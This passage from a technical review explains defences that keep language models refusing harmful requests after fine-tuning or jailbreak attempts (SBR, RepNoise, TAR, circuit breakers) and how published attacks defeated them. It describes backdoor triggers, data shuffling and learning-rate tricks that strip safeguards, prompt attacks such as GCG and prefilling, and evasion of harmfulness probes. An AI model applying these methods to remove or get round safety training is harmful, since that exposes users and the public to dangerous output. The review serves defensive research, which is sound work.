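Lu and colleagues chose the last layer because nothing comes after it except the unembedding matrix. If w is the matrix's row for a possible next token t, that token's score is

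score(t) = h · w

Suppose the token that begins a refusal has the row (1,0) and the token that begins a compliant answer has the row (0,1). A final state of (3,1) gives them scores of 3 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 88% and 12%. These probabilities stay the same as long as the final state does, whatever changes in the earlier layers. Moving the final state to (1,3) would reverse the probabilities, but the squared distance between the two states is 8. With one anchor and a λ of 50, the setting in the main experiments, that would add 400 to the loss.

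Constraining an earlier layer doesn't give the same certainty. If a penalty fixes the state in layer 10, fine-tuning can still change what layers 11 onwards add to it. Lu and colleagues therefore call the final state a bottleneck, a point that any computation leading to a harmful first token must pass through.

Work by Guo and colleagues gives another reason to act near the output. They found that harmless fine-tuning left safety-related representations in place but disrupted the later computation that turns them into refusals, mainly in the feed-forward blocks of the last layers.

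The mathematical argument holds only if the unembedding matrix stays fixed, as Lu and colleagues assume. It covers only the anchors and the first token of the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether the protection generalises to other harmful prompts.

### Results on partly harmful data

For the main test, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA for 20 epochs on four tasks. The tasks were SST2, news classification, school mathematics and general instructions. Each training set contained 10% harmful data and had 1,000 examples, except the one for general instructions, which had 700. SBR used eight anchors drawn at random from a pool of 24. A moderation model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 1,000 harmful prompts absent from the training data.

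The table gives averages over the four tasks. The task score is accuracy on three tasks and the win rate against a reference model on the fourth. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data while limiting changes to the weights. DeepAlign keeps the probabilities of the first few answer tokens close to those of the safe model.

| Defence | Harmful score | Task score |
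|---|---|---|
| None | 70.70% | 78.07% |
| Vaccine | 62.53% | 73.34% |
| Lisa | 52.45% | 73.50% |
| DeepAlign | 25.10% | 76.04% |
| SBR | 5.68% | 78.17% |

SBR's harmful score stayed between 5.1% and 6.2% on all four tasks. Its task score was effectively the same as with no defence, and the slight advantage came from the general instructions, which were tested with only 105 prompts.

Increasing the share of harmful data had little effect on SBR's harmful score. With 30% harmful data on SST2, the score was 7.3%, compared with 74.3% without a defence. The corresponding SBR scores were 6.2% on Qwen2.5 7B and 10.3% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The comparison with Vaccine on Qwen is unreliable because the table probably contains a copying error. Three of Vaccine's four harmful scores are identical to those in the Llama table, and so is the printed average, which does not fit the four Qwen scores.

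Lu and colleagues also tested a backdoor, in which a model is fine-tuned on data that makes it comply with harmful requests only when they contain a trigger phrase. Without a defence, the harmful score was 3.2% on ordinary harmful requests and 65.7% on requests with the trigger. SBR reduced these scores to 1.8% and 4.7%. Vaccine gave no protection, scoring 67.2% on triggered requests. A provider that tested only ordinary requests would have judged both the undefended model and the Vaccine model safe.

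SBR's stored states can be no safer than the model that produced them. Lu and colleagues say the method preserves existing refusals and cannot create them in a model without safety training. They did not measure over-refusal, a significant omission because the method pulls a model towards refusing.

### Why one anchor was enough

On SST2, a single anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random choices of anchors for each set size, so the result did not depend on one favourable prompt. They preferred eight anchors because accuracy was highest at that size, with only 7% more computation. Using 16 or more increased computation by 18% to 39% without a matching benefit.

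To explain the single-anchor result, they measured how far inputs were from the anchor, a request for bomb-making instructions, in the final layer of the safe model. Their distance measure averaged about 2.5 for 100 other harmful requests and 6.8 for 100 SST2 inputs. They argue that harmful requests share a small region of hidden-state space, so holding one point in that region also steadies its neighbours. Harmless inputs are further away and remain free to change. In a second measurement, harmful requests still clustered around the anchor after fine-tuning with SBR.

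This account is plausible, but SST2 is an easy comparison. Its inputs are sentences to classify by sentiment, while the harmful ones are mostly questions and requests for help. Some of the distance probably reflects the type of input, and a harmless question about chemistry or locks might lie much closer to the anchor. The harmful test prompts, the anchors and the harmful training data also all came from BeaverTails, although the three sets did not overlap. The experiment therefore shows generalisation to new prompts of a familiar kind, which is easier than generalisation to a new domain.

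### Whether the last layer is the reason

When Lu and colleagues applied the penalty to one earlier layer at a time, it did not protect the model.

| Layer with the penalty | Harmful score on SST2 |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| 2 | 76.8% |
| 30 | 55.9% |
| 32 (last) | 5.8% |

They tested the constraint at every second layer. The harmful score fell gradually as the constraint moved to later layers, up to layer 30, then dropped sharply at layer 32, the last one. They explain this by saying that the layers after the constrained one can rebuild the harmful behaviour. This fits the gradual decline, because a later constraint leaves fewer layers to rebuild it. If so, the large difference between layers 30 and 32 would mean that two layers are enough for most of the rebuilding.

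The scale of the hidden states could also contribute. States tend to get longer with depth as each layer adds to them, so a fixed λ may restrain an early layer less than a later one. Changing a state of length 1 by 10% gives a squared distance of 0.01, while the same relative change to a state of length 10 gives 1. Lu and colleagues do not report the test with λ adjusted for each layer.

Penalty strength also complicates the comparison between SBR and the paper's drift experiment. That experiment penalized drift in the hidden states of every layer, including the last, but with a λ of 0.5, a hundredth of SBR's usual setting. SBR left harmful scores elevated when λ was 5 or less. The two penalties may not be on the same scale, but some of SBR's advantage could come from its strength and its use of harmful prompts, as well as its position in the network.

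ProCon's results are compatible with the layer test, even though ProCon protected refusals much less well when it constrained only the last layer than when it constrained all of them. ProCon restrains a state along only one direction, so training can still change the next-token scores through thousands of other directions in the last layer. SBR instead fixes the whole state on harmful prompts. Acting at the last layer appears to help only if the constraint covers everything there that determines the output.

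### An outside test on malicious code

The only outside test of SBR published by early December 2026 appears to be in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, where Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a rival defence called SafeHold. They fine-tuned five models with LoRA on 300 harmful examples and asked the models for malicious code. They used about as many training steps as the original SBR tests, but a learning rate 20 times higher.

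Averaged over the five models and three benchmarks, attacks succeeded 95.08% of the time with no defence, 73.06% with SBR and 23.05% with SafeHold. Vaccine made almost no difference, at 93.92%. Lisa did far worse than SBR in the original tests but better than it here, at 47.37%.

SBR's average hides large differences between models. The table shows attack success on one of the benchmarks, a set of 198 harmful requests.

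| Model | Before fine-tuning | No defence | SBR | SafeHold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8.1% | 98.5% | 40.9% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 97.0% | 48.5% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% | 97.5% | 52.5% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 37.9% | 98.5% | 79.8% | 39.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 32.3% |

SBR prevented about two thirds of the increase in attack success on Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the original experiments, but none of the increase on Mistral.

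The conditions differed in several ways, so these figures are not a failed replication. The models were also less safe before any fine-tuning, when attacks succeeded 52.03% of the time on average over the three benchmarks. SBR is designed only to preserve the original model's behaviour, and relative to that starting rate, it prevented about half of the damage from fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues also counted an answer as a successful attack if it engaged with the request, even without clearly severe harm, which is a looser standard than many other studies use.

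They also had an interest in the outcome, since they were comparing SBR with their own method. Even so, the test seriously challenges the claim that SBR keeps a model safe however its weights change. The experiment cannot show whether the higher learning rate, the larger share of harmful data or the change of subject caused most of the decline, which a provider would need to know.

### What happens after the first token

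One possible reason for the weaker protection is that SBR restrains the model only at the end of the prompt. Fixing the final hidden state there also fixes the probabilities of the first answer token. To choose the second token, the model computes a new hidden state using weights that the customer's data may have changed, and it attends to earlier layers' states for the prompt, which SBR does not restrain. The design therefore means that a model could begin a refusal exactly as before and then continue differently. Lu and colleagues did not test this separately, but their harmful scores cover whole answers, so the later tokens evidently stayed safe in most of their experiments.

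Tian and colleagues found that a model can produce harmful content even when it is likely to start by refusing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on harmful code data without a defence, then grouped 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal. For 32 requests, that probability was between 0.9 and 1, yet the model still produced harmful content for 22 of them.

They also tested a defence similar to SBR. For eight harmful prompts, it kept the probabilities of the first answer token near those of the safe model, using the KL divergence instead of the distance between hidden states. The complete SafeHold method also trains the model on every token of a fixed refusal to the same prompts.

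| Part of SafeHold in use | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Anchoring the first token's probabilities | 71.91% |
| Anchoring, plus training on the first refusal token | 61.68% |
| Training on the whole refusal, without anchoring | 43.34% |
| Anchoring, plus training on the whole refusal | 23.05% |

Training on the later tokens clearly helped. Anchoring alone also gave a result close to SBR's 73.06%, which suggests but does not show that the two have a similar weakness. Anchoring may have failed to carry over from the eight prompts to other requests, in which case the first token would have changed too. A stronger penalty gave erratic results. On Llama 3.1 8B, average attack success was 76.67% at a strength of 0.6, 47.22% at 1.5 and 92.39% at 3. All the variants used one random seed, so some of the variation could be due to chance. A direct test would apply SBR and record whether each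 harmful answer begins with a refusal.

### Attackers outside its reach

Like ProCon, SBR works only if the provider runs the fine-tuning, so it cannot protect open weights. Lu and colleagues also state that SBR does not directly address jailbreak prompts.

The customer of a fine-tuning service still chooses the training data. The published tests used ordinary harmful examples and a standard backdoor, neither designed with SBR in mind. How well SBR withstands an attacker who knows about it and adapts the data accordingly is unknown.

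## How RepNoise removes harmful information from hidden states

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise, a defence for models with open weights. RepNoise changes the hidden states for harmful text before the model is released, and aims to leave nothing useful for later harmful training to recover. Like circuit breakers, it directly alters the representations of harmful content, whereas ProCon and SBR try to limit changes to hidden states during fine-tuning.

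RepNoise is based on evidence that safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. If an ability were removed, an attacker would have to teach it to the model again. The paper defines a defence as successful if this takes more training than the attacker can do.

RepNoise resisted every attack in the paper's main tests, while Vaccine failed against all but the weakest. A later team showed that shuffling the attacker's data could alone defeat RepNoise. Several results also suggest that much of the harmful information remained in the model.

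### Removing information and hiding it

The paper defines information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a hidden state Z and the text Y that should follow from it,

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the text, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains given the state Z. Suppose a harmful answer continues with one of two equally likely words, so the uncertainty is one bit. The mutual information is one bit if the state determines the next word, and zero if both words remain equally likely given the state. In the second case, no method of reading the state can predict the word better than guessing.

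A hidden state can also contain information that the model no longer uses. Suppose the second number in a hidden state determines the next word, but a later layer multiplies that number by zero. The model can no longer choose the right word, and a test of its answers would suggest that the knowledge was gone. But the hidden state still carries the full bit, and changing one weight would make it usable again.

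### The three parts of the loss

Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails dataset, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. RepNoise trains the model to minimise

total loss = L_safe − α × log(L_harm) + β × D

L_safe is the ordinary loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's ability to write normally and to refuse.

L_harm is the loss on the harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training increases it, which makes those answers less likely. RepNoise computes this loss at every layer, by applying the unembedding matrix to the layer's output, and averages the results. The loss can grow without limit, so RepNoise takes its logarithm to keep it from dominating the total. When L_harm rises from 10 to 20, its logarithm rises by only 0.7.

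D is the distance between random noise and the hidden states for harmful answers, also averaged over the layers. Both D and L_harm leave out the words of the question, because the model has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

RepNoise calculates D with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of points differ. It relies on a similarity function that gives 1 for identical points and almost 0 for distant ones:

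MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same distribution, points resemble members of the other set as much as members of their own, so the terms cancel and the result is close to zero.

MMD can detect differences that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose set A contains the numbers −1 and 1, set B contains 0 and 0, and the similarity of two numbers at distance d is exp(−d²/2). Both sets average 0. But the average similarity is 0.57 within A (counting each number's similarity to itself), 1 within B and 0.61 between them, so MMD² is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35.

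Even a D of zero would not prove that the information was gone, because RepNoise compares the harmful states with noise as a group, while the network still gives each text its own state. States that look random as a group could still encode individual texts, much as an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. The paper's theory sets a stricter goal, that the state for each input should follow the noise distribution. MMD is a practical substitute that needs only samples.

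### Results on familiar harmful data

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B Chat by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, for one epoch at three learning rates. A trained classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful, and the model's score is the average, from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.05 before the attacks, with or without RepNoise. The "no noise" column shows results for a simpler defence that lowers the loss on safe answers and raises it on harmful ones.

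| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No defence | Vaccine | No noise | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

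This was the best case for the defence, because RepNoise had trained on the same examples that the attack used. It did almost as well when the attack used categories of harm left out of its training, with scores of 0.14 or less. It also kept scores at or below 0.12 on Llama 2 13B and four smaller Qwen models, with settings tuned separately for each model. Some of the lowest scores came from models that had begun to output gibberish, so those scores are not evidence that the models still refused harmful requests.

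RepNoise did little harm to ordinary use. Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed by at most 0.02, and the model learned five harmless tasks as well as before. But it became more cautious about safe questions that merely sound dangerous. It fully answered 71% of them, down from 88%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals.

Rosati and colleagues report that RepNoise was also fragile. The table shows how one change to the defence affected the score after the attack in the last row above.

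| Change to the defence | Score after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 |
| No noise term (D) | 0.71 |
| No term for harmful answers (L_harm) | 0.74 |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two epochs instead of one | 0.78 |
| β of 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| β of 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 training questions instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 instead of 42 | 0.77 |

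The last two rows are the most worrying, because a random seed sets the chance elements of a run and has no bearing on the quality of a method. The paper contradicts itself about seed 17, which it elsewhere describes as more resistant than the standard seed. Stronger attacks broke the standard version too. With 10,000 examples, the score reached 0.74 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, and attacks at 8 × 10⁻⁵ succeeded when run for two epochs.

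### Whether the removal reaches deep into the network

Rosati and colleagues believe that RepNoise works because it removes harmful information at every depth. To test this, they froze some layers during the defence training and then attacked the model.

| Frozen layers | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 examples | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
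| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RepNoise evidently has to change the early layers, since freezing them removed all of its protection, but it is less clear why. Changes in early layers could remove harmful information, store it in a form that later layers cannot use, or make training less stable. Depth also doesn't easily explain why freezing the last layer alone weakened the defence against 10,000 examples, while freezing a block of twelve late layers did not. This difference may be due to chance, since the results vary considerably with the random seed.

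Rosati and colleagues tested for harmful information more directly with linear probes. They trained the probes on 15,000 question-and-answer pairs to tell harmful text from harmless text using the hidden states at each layer. The probes were significantly less accurate on an early version of RepNoise, with β set to 4, than on the original model. But on the version used for the main results, with β set to 0.001, average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which could be due to chance.

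The version that resisted attacks best had lost almost none of the information that the probes could detect. In the search for good settings, a β of 4 gave a score of 0.65 after the strongest main attack, compared with 0.12 for a β of 0.001. If removing this information protected the model, the order should be reversed. Two settings are little evidence, though, and the paper is inconsistent about whether β weights the noise or the loss on harmful answers. The probes also test only whether a model can recognise harmful text, which takes less information than writing it.

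Harmful fine-tuning did not raise the probes' accuracy either, with or without RepNoise. Rosati and colleagues conclude that an attack uses information about harm that the model already has. This fits the later finding by Cao and colleagues that models can still recognise harmful requests after they stop refusing them.

### Attacks with other data

The protection did not carry over well to unfamiliar data. Rosati and colleagues trained RepNoise on BeaverTails, then attacked with 100 examples based on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful questions. This raised the score to 0.74, while 100 BeaverTails examples under the same conditions raised it only to 0.06. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered the score to 0.01, so a developer would need to anticipate what kinds of data attackers might use. Another attack taught the model to continue toxic text instead of answering questions,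 and its weakest version did more damage with RepNoise (0.63) than without it (0.40).

Two further tests used data with no harmful requests. One used ten obedience examples, known as identity-shifting data, like those in the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. The other used the whole Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful questions from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | No defence | RepNoise |
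|---|---|---|
| Identity-shifting | 1.02 → 4.2 | 1.03 → 3.4 |
| Alpaca | 1.02 → 1.68 | 1.16 → 2.13 |

The figures do not support the paper's claim that RepNoise defends against both the identity-shifting data and Alpaca. On the identity-shifting data, RepNoise reduced the rise by about a quarter, but a rating of 3.4 is still high. On Alpaca, the defended model was slightly worse than the undefended one before fine-tuning and clearly worse afterwards. These tests also used different settings from the main ones, with β at 4, so the main version might do better or worse. RepNoise also had mixed results in the ICML experiment on harmless customer data.

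### What changed when others repeated the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the RepNoise model that Rosati and colleagues had released. They mostly used attacks that Rosati and colleagues had claimed the model could withstand, and they reproduced the published results when they ran the original code unchanged.

That code always presented the attacker's data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the results varied widely. At the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. If one run in five succeeds, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Rosati and colleagues put the cost of a 10,000-example attack at about 1.40 Canadian dollars.

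Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks then succeeded consistently, and RepNoise made no visible difference. Part of the reason may be an error in the original code, which calculated the attacker's loss on the question and the blank filler after each answer, as well as on the answer itself. This error may have made the published attacks weaker than intended.

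The RepNoise paper describes its test questions as unseen, but 75.3% of them also appeared in the data for the defence and the attack. Qi and colleagues built new attack and test sets from BeaverTails with no overlap, and the defended model still became about as harmful as the undefended one.

Qi and colleagues also examined a defence called TAR (tamper attack resistance). Its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers could not remove it even with hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. TAR first pushes the hidden states for dangerous text towards random vectors, as RepNoise does. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks fail. Qi and colleagues tested a Llama 3 8B model in which TAR was supposed to have erased knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured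 this knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25% and the original model scored about 71%.

The choice of seed changed the conclusion here too. For three attacks that the TAR paper had reported as failures or partial successes, the best of five runs brought accuracy back above 60%. A gentler learning-rate schedule made the attack reliable. TAR had apparently worked by making the first training steps unstable, and smaller initial steps avoided that instability. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that LoRA largely broke the defence, but it accounted for only 2 of the 28 attacks in their evaluation, so the average result hid this weakness.

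Prompt format affected the TAR model's scores even before any fine-tuning. The first released version scored near 25% on plainly formatted questions, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues added the model's usual chat template and read its full answers. It had therefore kept more of the knowledge than the standard test showed. A second version, trained on corrected data, no longer had this problem. But it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and its accuracy on school mathematics was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

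### Removal, concealment and the authors' later work

To test whether the defences had removed harmful information or only hidden it, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the defended models on data that did not contain it. Such training should not restore information that is really gone. For RepNoise, they used either 100 identity-shifting examples or 100 ordinary Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' representation matching. Either set largely restored the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. For TAR, they used the text that the defence had deliberately left alone, and the model recovered much of its accuracy on the weapons-related test.

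This is strong evidence of concealment, and it agrees with the probe results. It also points to a difficulty with trying to remove harmful information, because many harmful answers draw on ordinary knowledge, such as chemistry or how locks work, that a useful model has to keep. A defence can make the model worse at using that knowledge for harm, but it can't remove the knowledge without damaging harmless answers.

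Qi and colleagues checked their re-implementations with both original teams, and thanked Rosati and Tamirisa for feedback. Neither team appears to have published a point-by-point reply by early December 2026. The closest to one is a theoretical paper from October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, in which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cite Qi's results as evidence of limited robustness and do not dispute them. They argue that even removing information completely would not guarantee slow recovery.

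A simple example is a model with one weight a, whose hidden state for an input x is ax. The input is either −1 or 1, and the attacker wants the output to equal x. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the hidden state is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. The attacker's loss is (a − 1)²/2, which has a gradient of −1 at a = 0, so one training step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, and the model is then always right.

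Now suppose the state is abx, where a and b are weights. If a = 0 and b = 1, the model again recovers in one step. If both are 0, the gradients are also zero, so this kind of training never recovers anything. The mutual information is zero in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to predict how long an attack would take. The original RepNoise paper argued, under strong simplifying assumptions, that minimising mutual information would make a harmful model as hard as possible to reach.

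The 2026 paper also tests a language model whose developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its original training data. Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the model's weights without changing any of its outputs, then fine-tuned it on questions about the missing subject. Its accuracy on the training questions reached 69.3%, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for an unfiltered model. On new questions it scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model, so filtering may still have had some benefit. They conclude that a guarantee would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make over the whole course of training, and that no measurement of the information in the released model can provide such a limit.

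## How circuit breakers redirect harmful representations

Rosati and colleagues built RepNoise to resist people who retrain a model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead addresses attackers who leave the weights unchanged and look for a prompt that gets past the refusals. The paper's method, circuit breaking, trains the model before release so that its hidden states move away from their usual direction once it starts to produce harmful text. The answer then usually becomes gibberish.

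In the original tests, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate to below 10% with little loss of capability. Human testers later obtained harmful answers to about half of their requests. Most of the evidence suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning undoes the defence.

### Acting on the answer, whatever the prompt

An attacker can disguise a harmful request in many ways. Adversarial training such as R2D2 prepares a model for particular attacks but may leave it vulnerable to others. Zou and colleagues focused on the harmful answer instead of the attack. Whatever the prompt, a model that writes a harmful answer has to compute hidden states that encode the harmful content. If those states are similar for every prompt that leads to the answer, a defence that acts on them doesn't need to anticipate the attack, and the developer needs only examples of what the model should never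 write.

A circuit breaker can also act at any token in the answer, not only the first few, so the attacker has to avoid triggering it until the answer is complete.

The protection depends on the subject of the request. Zou and colleagues divided their harmful data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was generally best protected against requests in the category it had trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against the others better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. A developer who leaves a kind of harm out of the training data can therefore expect weaker protection against it.

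### The two datasets

The first dataset, the circuit breaker set, contains harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues generated it with a language model that had no safety training. They removed examples whose wording closely resembled requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing.

The second dataset, the retain set, contains text on which the model should behave as before. It consists of ordinary conversations and prompts from a test for exaggerated refusals. Llama 3 8B already refused most plainly worded harmful requests, so the researchers also added refusals to its retain set so that training would preserve this behaviour.

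Because the model already refuses some harmful requests, a harmful request can put it into the states that lead to a refusal. Training would then disrupt those states instead of the ones that produce harm. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that contained a harmful answer but no request, which lowered the average success rate of six attacks on Llama 3 from 5.8% to 2.5%. Including refusals in the retain set raised the rate from 0.6% to 2.5%, but without those refusals the model lost some of its general ability.

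### The two losses

Training uses two copies of the model. One is frozen, and the other has trainable LoRA matrices. Both copies process the same text. Let h be the hidden state at a given layer and token in the frozen copy, and h′ the hidden state at the same layer and token in the trained copy.

On harmful text, the program minimises the rerouting loss:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

Suppose the original state is (3,4). A new state of (4,−3) is at right angles to it and gives a loss of 0. The loss is also 0 for (−3,−4), whose cosine with the original is −1, because the formula replaces negative values with 0. The loss therefore doesn't push a state beyond a right angle.

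On harmless text, the program minimises the L2 distance between the states:

retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

This loss also counts changes in length, so it keeps harmless states close to the originals in every respect.

RepNoise pushes harmful states towards random noise, and Zou and colleagues tried random targets too. On Llama 3, two versions failed to train properly, and a third left average attack success at 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss, which pushes harmful states to a right angle with their original direction. On Mistral 7B, a random target gave a lower attack success rate than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower score for conversation quality (7.1 against 7.5 out of 10). The cosine loss was a compromise between safety and ability, and it needed less tuning.

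### How the weights change during training

The total loss combines the two, with weights that depend on the current step t and the total number of steps T:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

At t = 0, the first weight is α and the second is 0, so all the weight is on rerouting. At t = T, both are α/2. On Llama 3, α was 10 and training lasted 150 steps, which gives these values:

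| Step | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 |

The starting loss weights make sense because LoRA initially leaves the model unchanged. The two copies are identical, so the cosine on harmful text is 1 and the distance on harmless text is 0, which leaves nothing to repair on harmless text. As rerouting changes the model, the states for harmless text also begin to move, and the second loss term, whose weight is growing, pulls them back.

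Suppose the cosine on harmful text is 0.4 and the distance on harmless text is 1.2. With the starting weights, the total loss is 10 × 0.4 = 4, all of it from harmful text. Halfway through training, it is 7.5 × 0.4 + 2.5 × 1.2 = 6, with half from each kind of text. With the final weights, it is 5 × 0.4 + 5 × 1.2 = 8, with three quarters from harmless text. The two terms can contribute unequally even when their weights are equal, because the cosine cannot exceed 1 but the distance has no upper limit.

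Each training step draws a batch from each dataset, runs both batches through both copies of the model, compares the hidden states at layers 10 and 20, and updates the LoRA matrices in layers 0 to 20. The procedure took about 20 minutes per model on one A100 GPU. The finished model runs at normal speed and needs no separate filter.

To check that training had the intended effect, Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 the opening of a harmful answer. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine between the trained and original models' states fell sharply before the model wrote any tokens of its own. Some states also had much larger norms, although neither loss rewards this. In a test on Mistral with a disguised key word, the change came only after the model had started writing. A model with circuit breakers may therefore begin a harmful answer before its text becomes meaningless.

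### What the 2024 tests found

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench requests, both with no attack and with nine kinds of attack, none of which they had used in training. The table shows how often the models complied before and after circuit breaking. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the tested model complies. The input embedding attack changes the numbers that represent the prompt, and the steering attack changes hidden states while the model runs.

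| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% → 23.3% | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% → 11.2% | 44.5% → 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% → 15.7% | 80.4% → 9.6% |
| Steering | 73.7% → 6.2% | 91.2% → 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |

Attacks on R2D2, the adversarially trained version of Mistral, succeeded 31.7% of the time on average. R2D2 did better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it had trained on (7.8% versus 11.2%), but much worse against prefilling (46.9% versus 4.9%). This fits the argument that a defence aimed at harmful answers carries over to new attacks more easily than one aimed at particular prompts.

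Three tests, prefilling, input embeddings and steering, account for about two thirds of the original Llama 3 model's average, and all three require more than writing a prompt. Over the other seven tests, the average fell from 17.8% to 2.4%. This is still a large relative reduction, but the original model was already fairly safe against ordinary prompts.

Circuit breakers reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Conversation quality scores fell from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3 and from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral, and average scores on six knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most half a point. Over-refusal rose more noticeably. On 500 harmless requests from real users, Llama 3 failed to give a proper answer 6.2% of the time, up from 2.2%, and Mistral 3.4%, up from 2.0%.

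Zou and colleagues also introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling hidden states. The attack success rate against Cygnet was 0% in nine of the ten tests and 7.9% in the test that used input embeddings. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama 3 on the ability tests. The paper describes the reduction in harmful output as roughly two orders of magnitude, but the average attack success rates it reports, 38.1% for the original model and 0.8% for Cygnet, differ by a factor of about 48.

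The same training also reduced compliance with harmful requests in two other settings. In a model that accepts images, compliance under an attack that alters the image fell from 91.0% to 14.3%. The other test used Llama 3 as an agent that can call software tools, and the researchers forced it to begin its response with a tool call. The training reduced compliance in this test from 82% to 14%.

### Rerouting compared with reading

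If a model's hidden states show when it is writing something harmful, a provider could monitor them and stop the answer. Zou and colleagues compared this approach, called harmfulness probing, with rerouting. They trained probes on the same two datasets, using the hidden states for each token of an answer at one layer. If a probe flagged any token, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal.

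A probe that checks every token needs a strict threshold. Even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless token in 10,000, and the errors were independent, it would interrupt about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the threshold so that the probes and the rerouted models interrupted or refused about the same share of harmless requests. The table gives average attack success over five of the ten tests.

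| Defence | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original refusals | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting had the lowest average on both models, but probes achieved most of the reduction without changing the model. On Mistral, the neural network probe did slightly better than rerouting against input embeddings (13.0% versus 15.7%) and manually written attacks (5.2% versus 6.8%).

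These results probably overstate how well the probes work, because the attackers didn't know about them and didn't try to evade them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using both methods together. The better choice also depends on who runs the model. A provider can attach a probe to a closed model and update it at any time, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe. Rerouting is part of the weights, so the downloaded model at least includes it.

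### A stronger test on input embeddings

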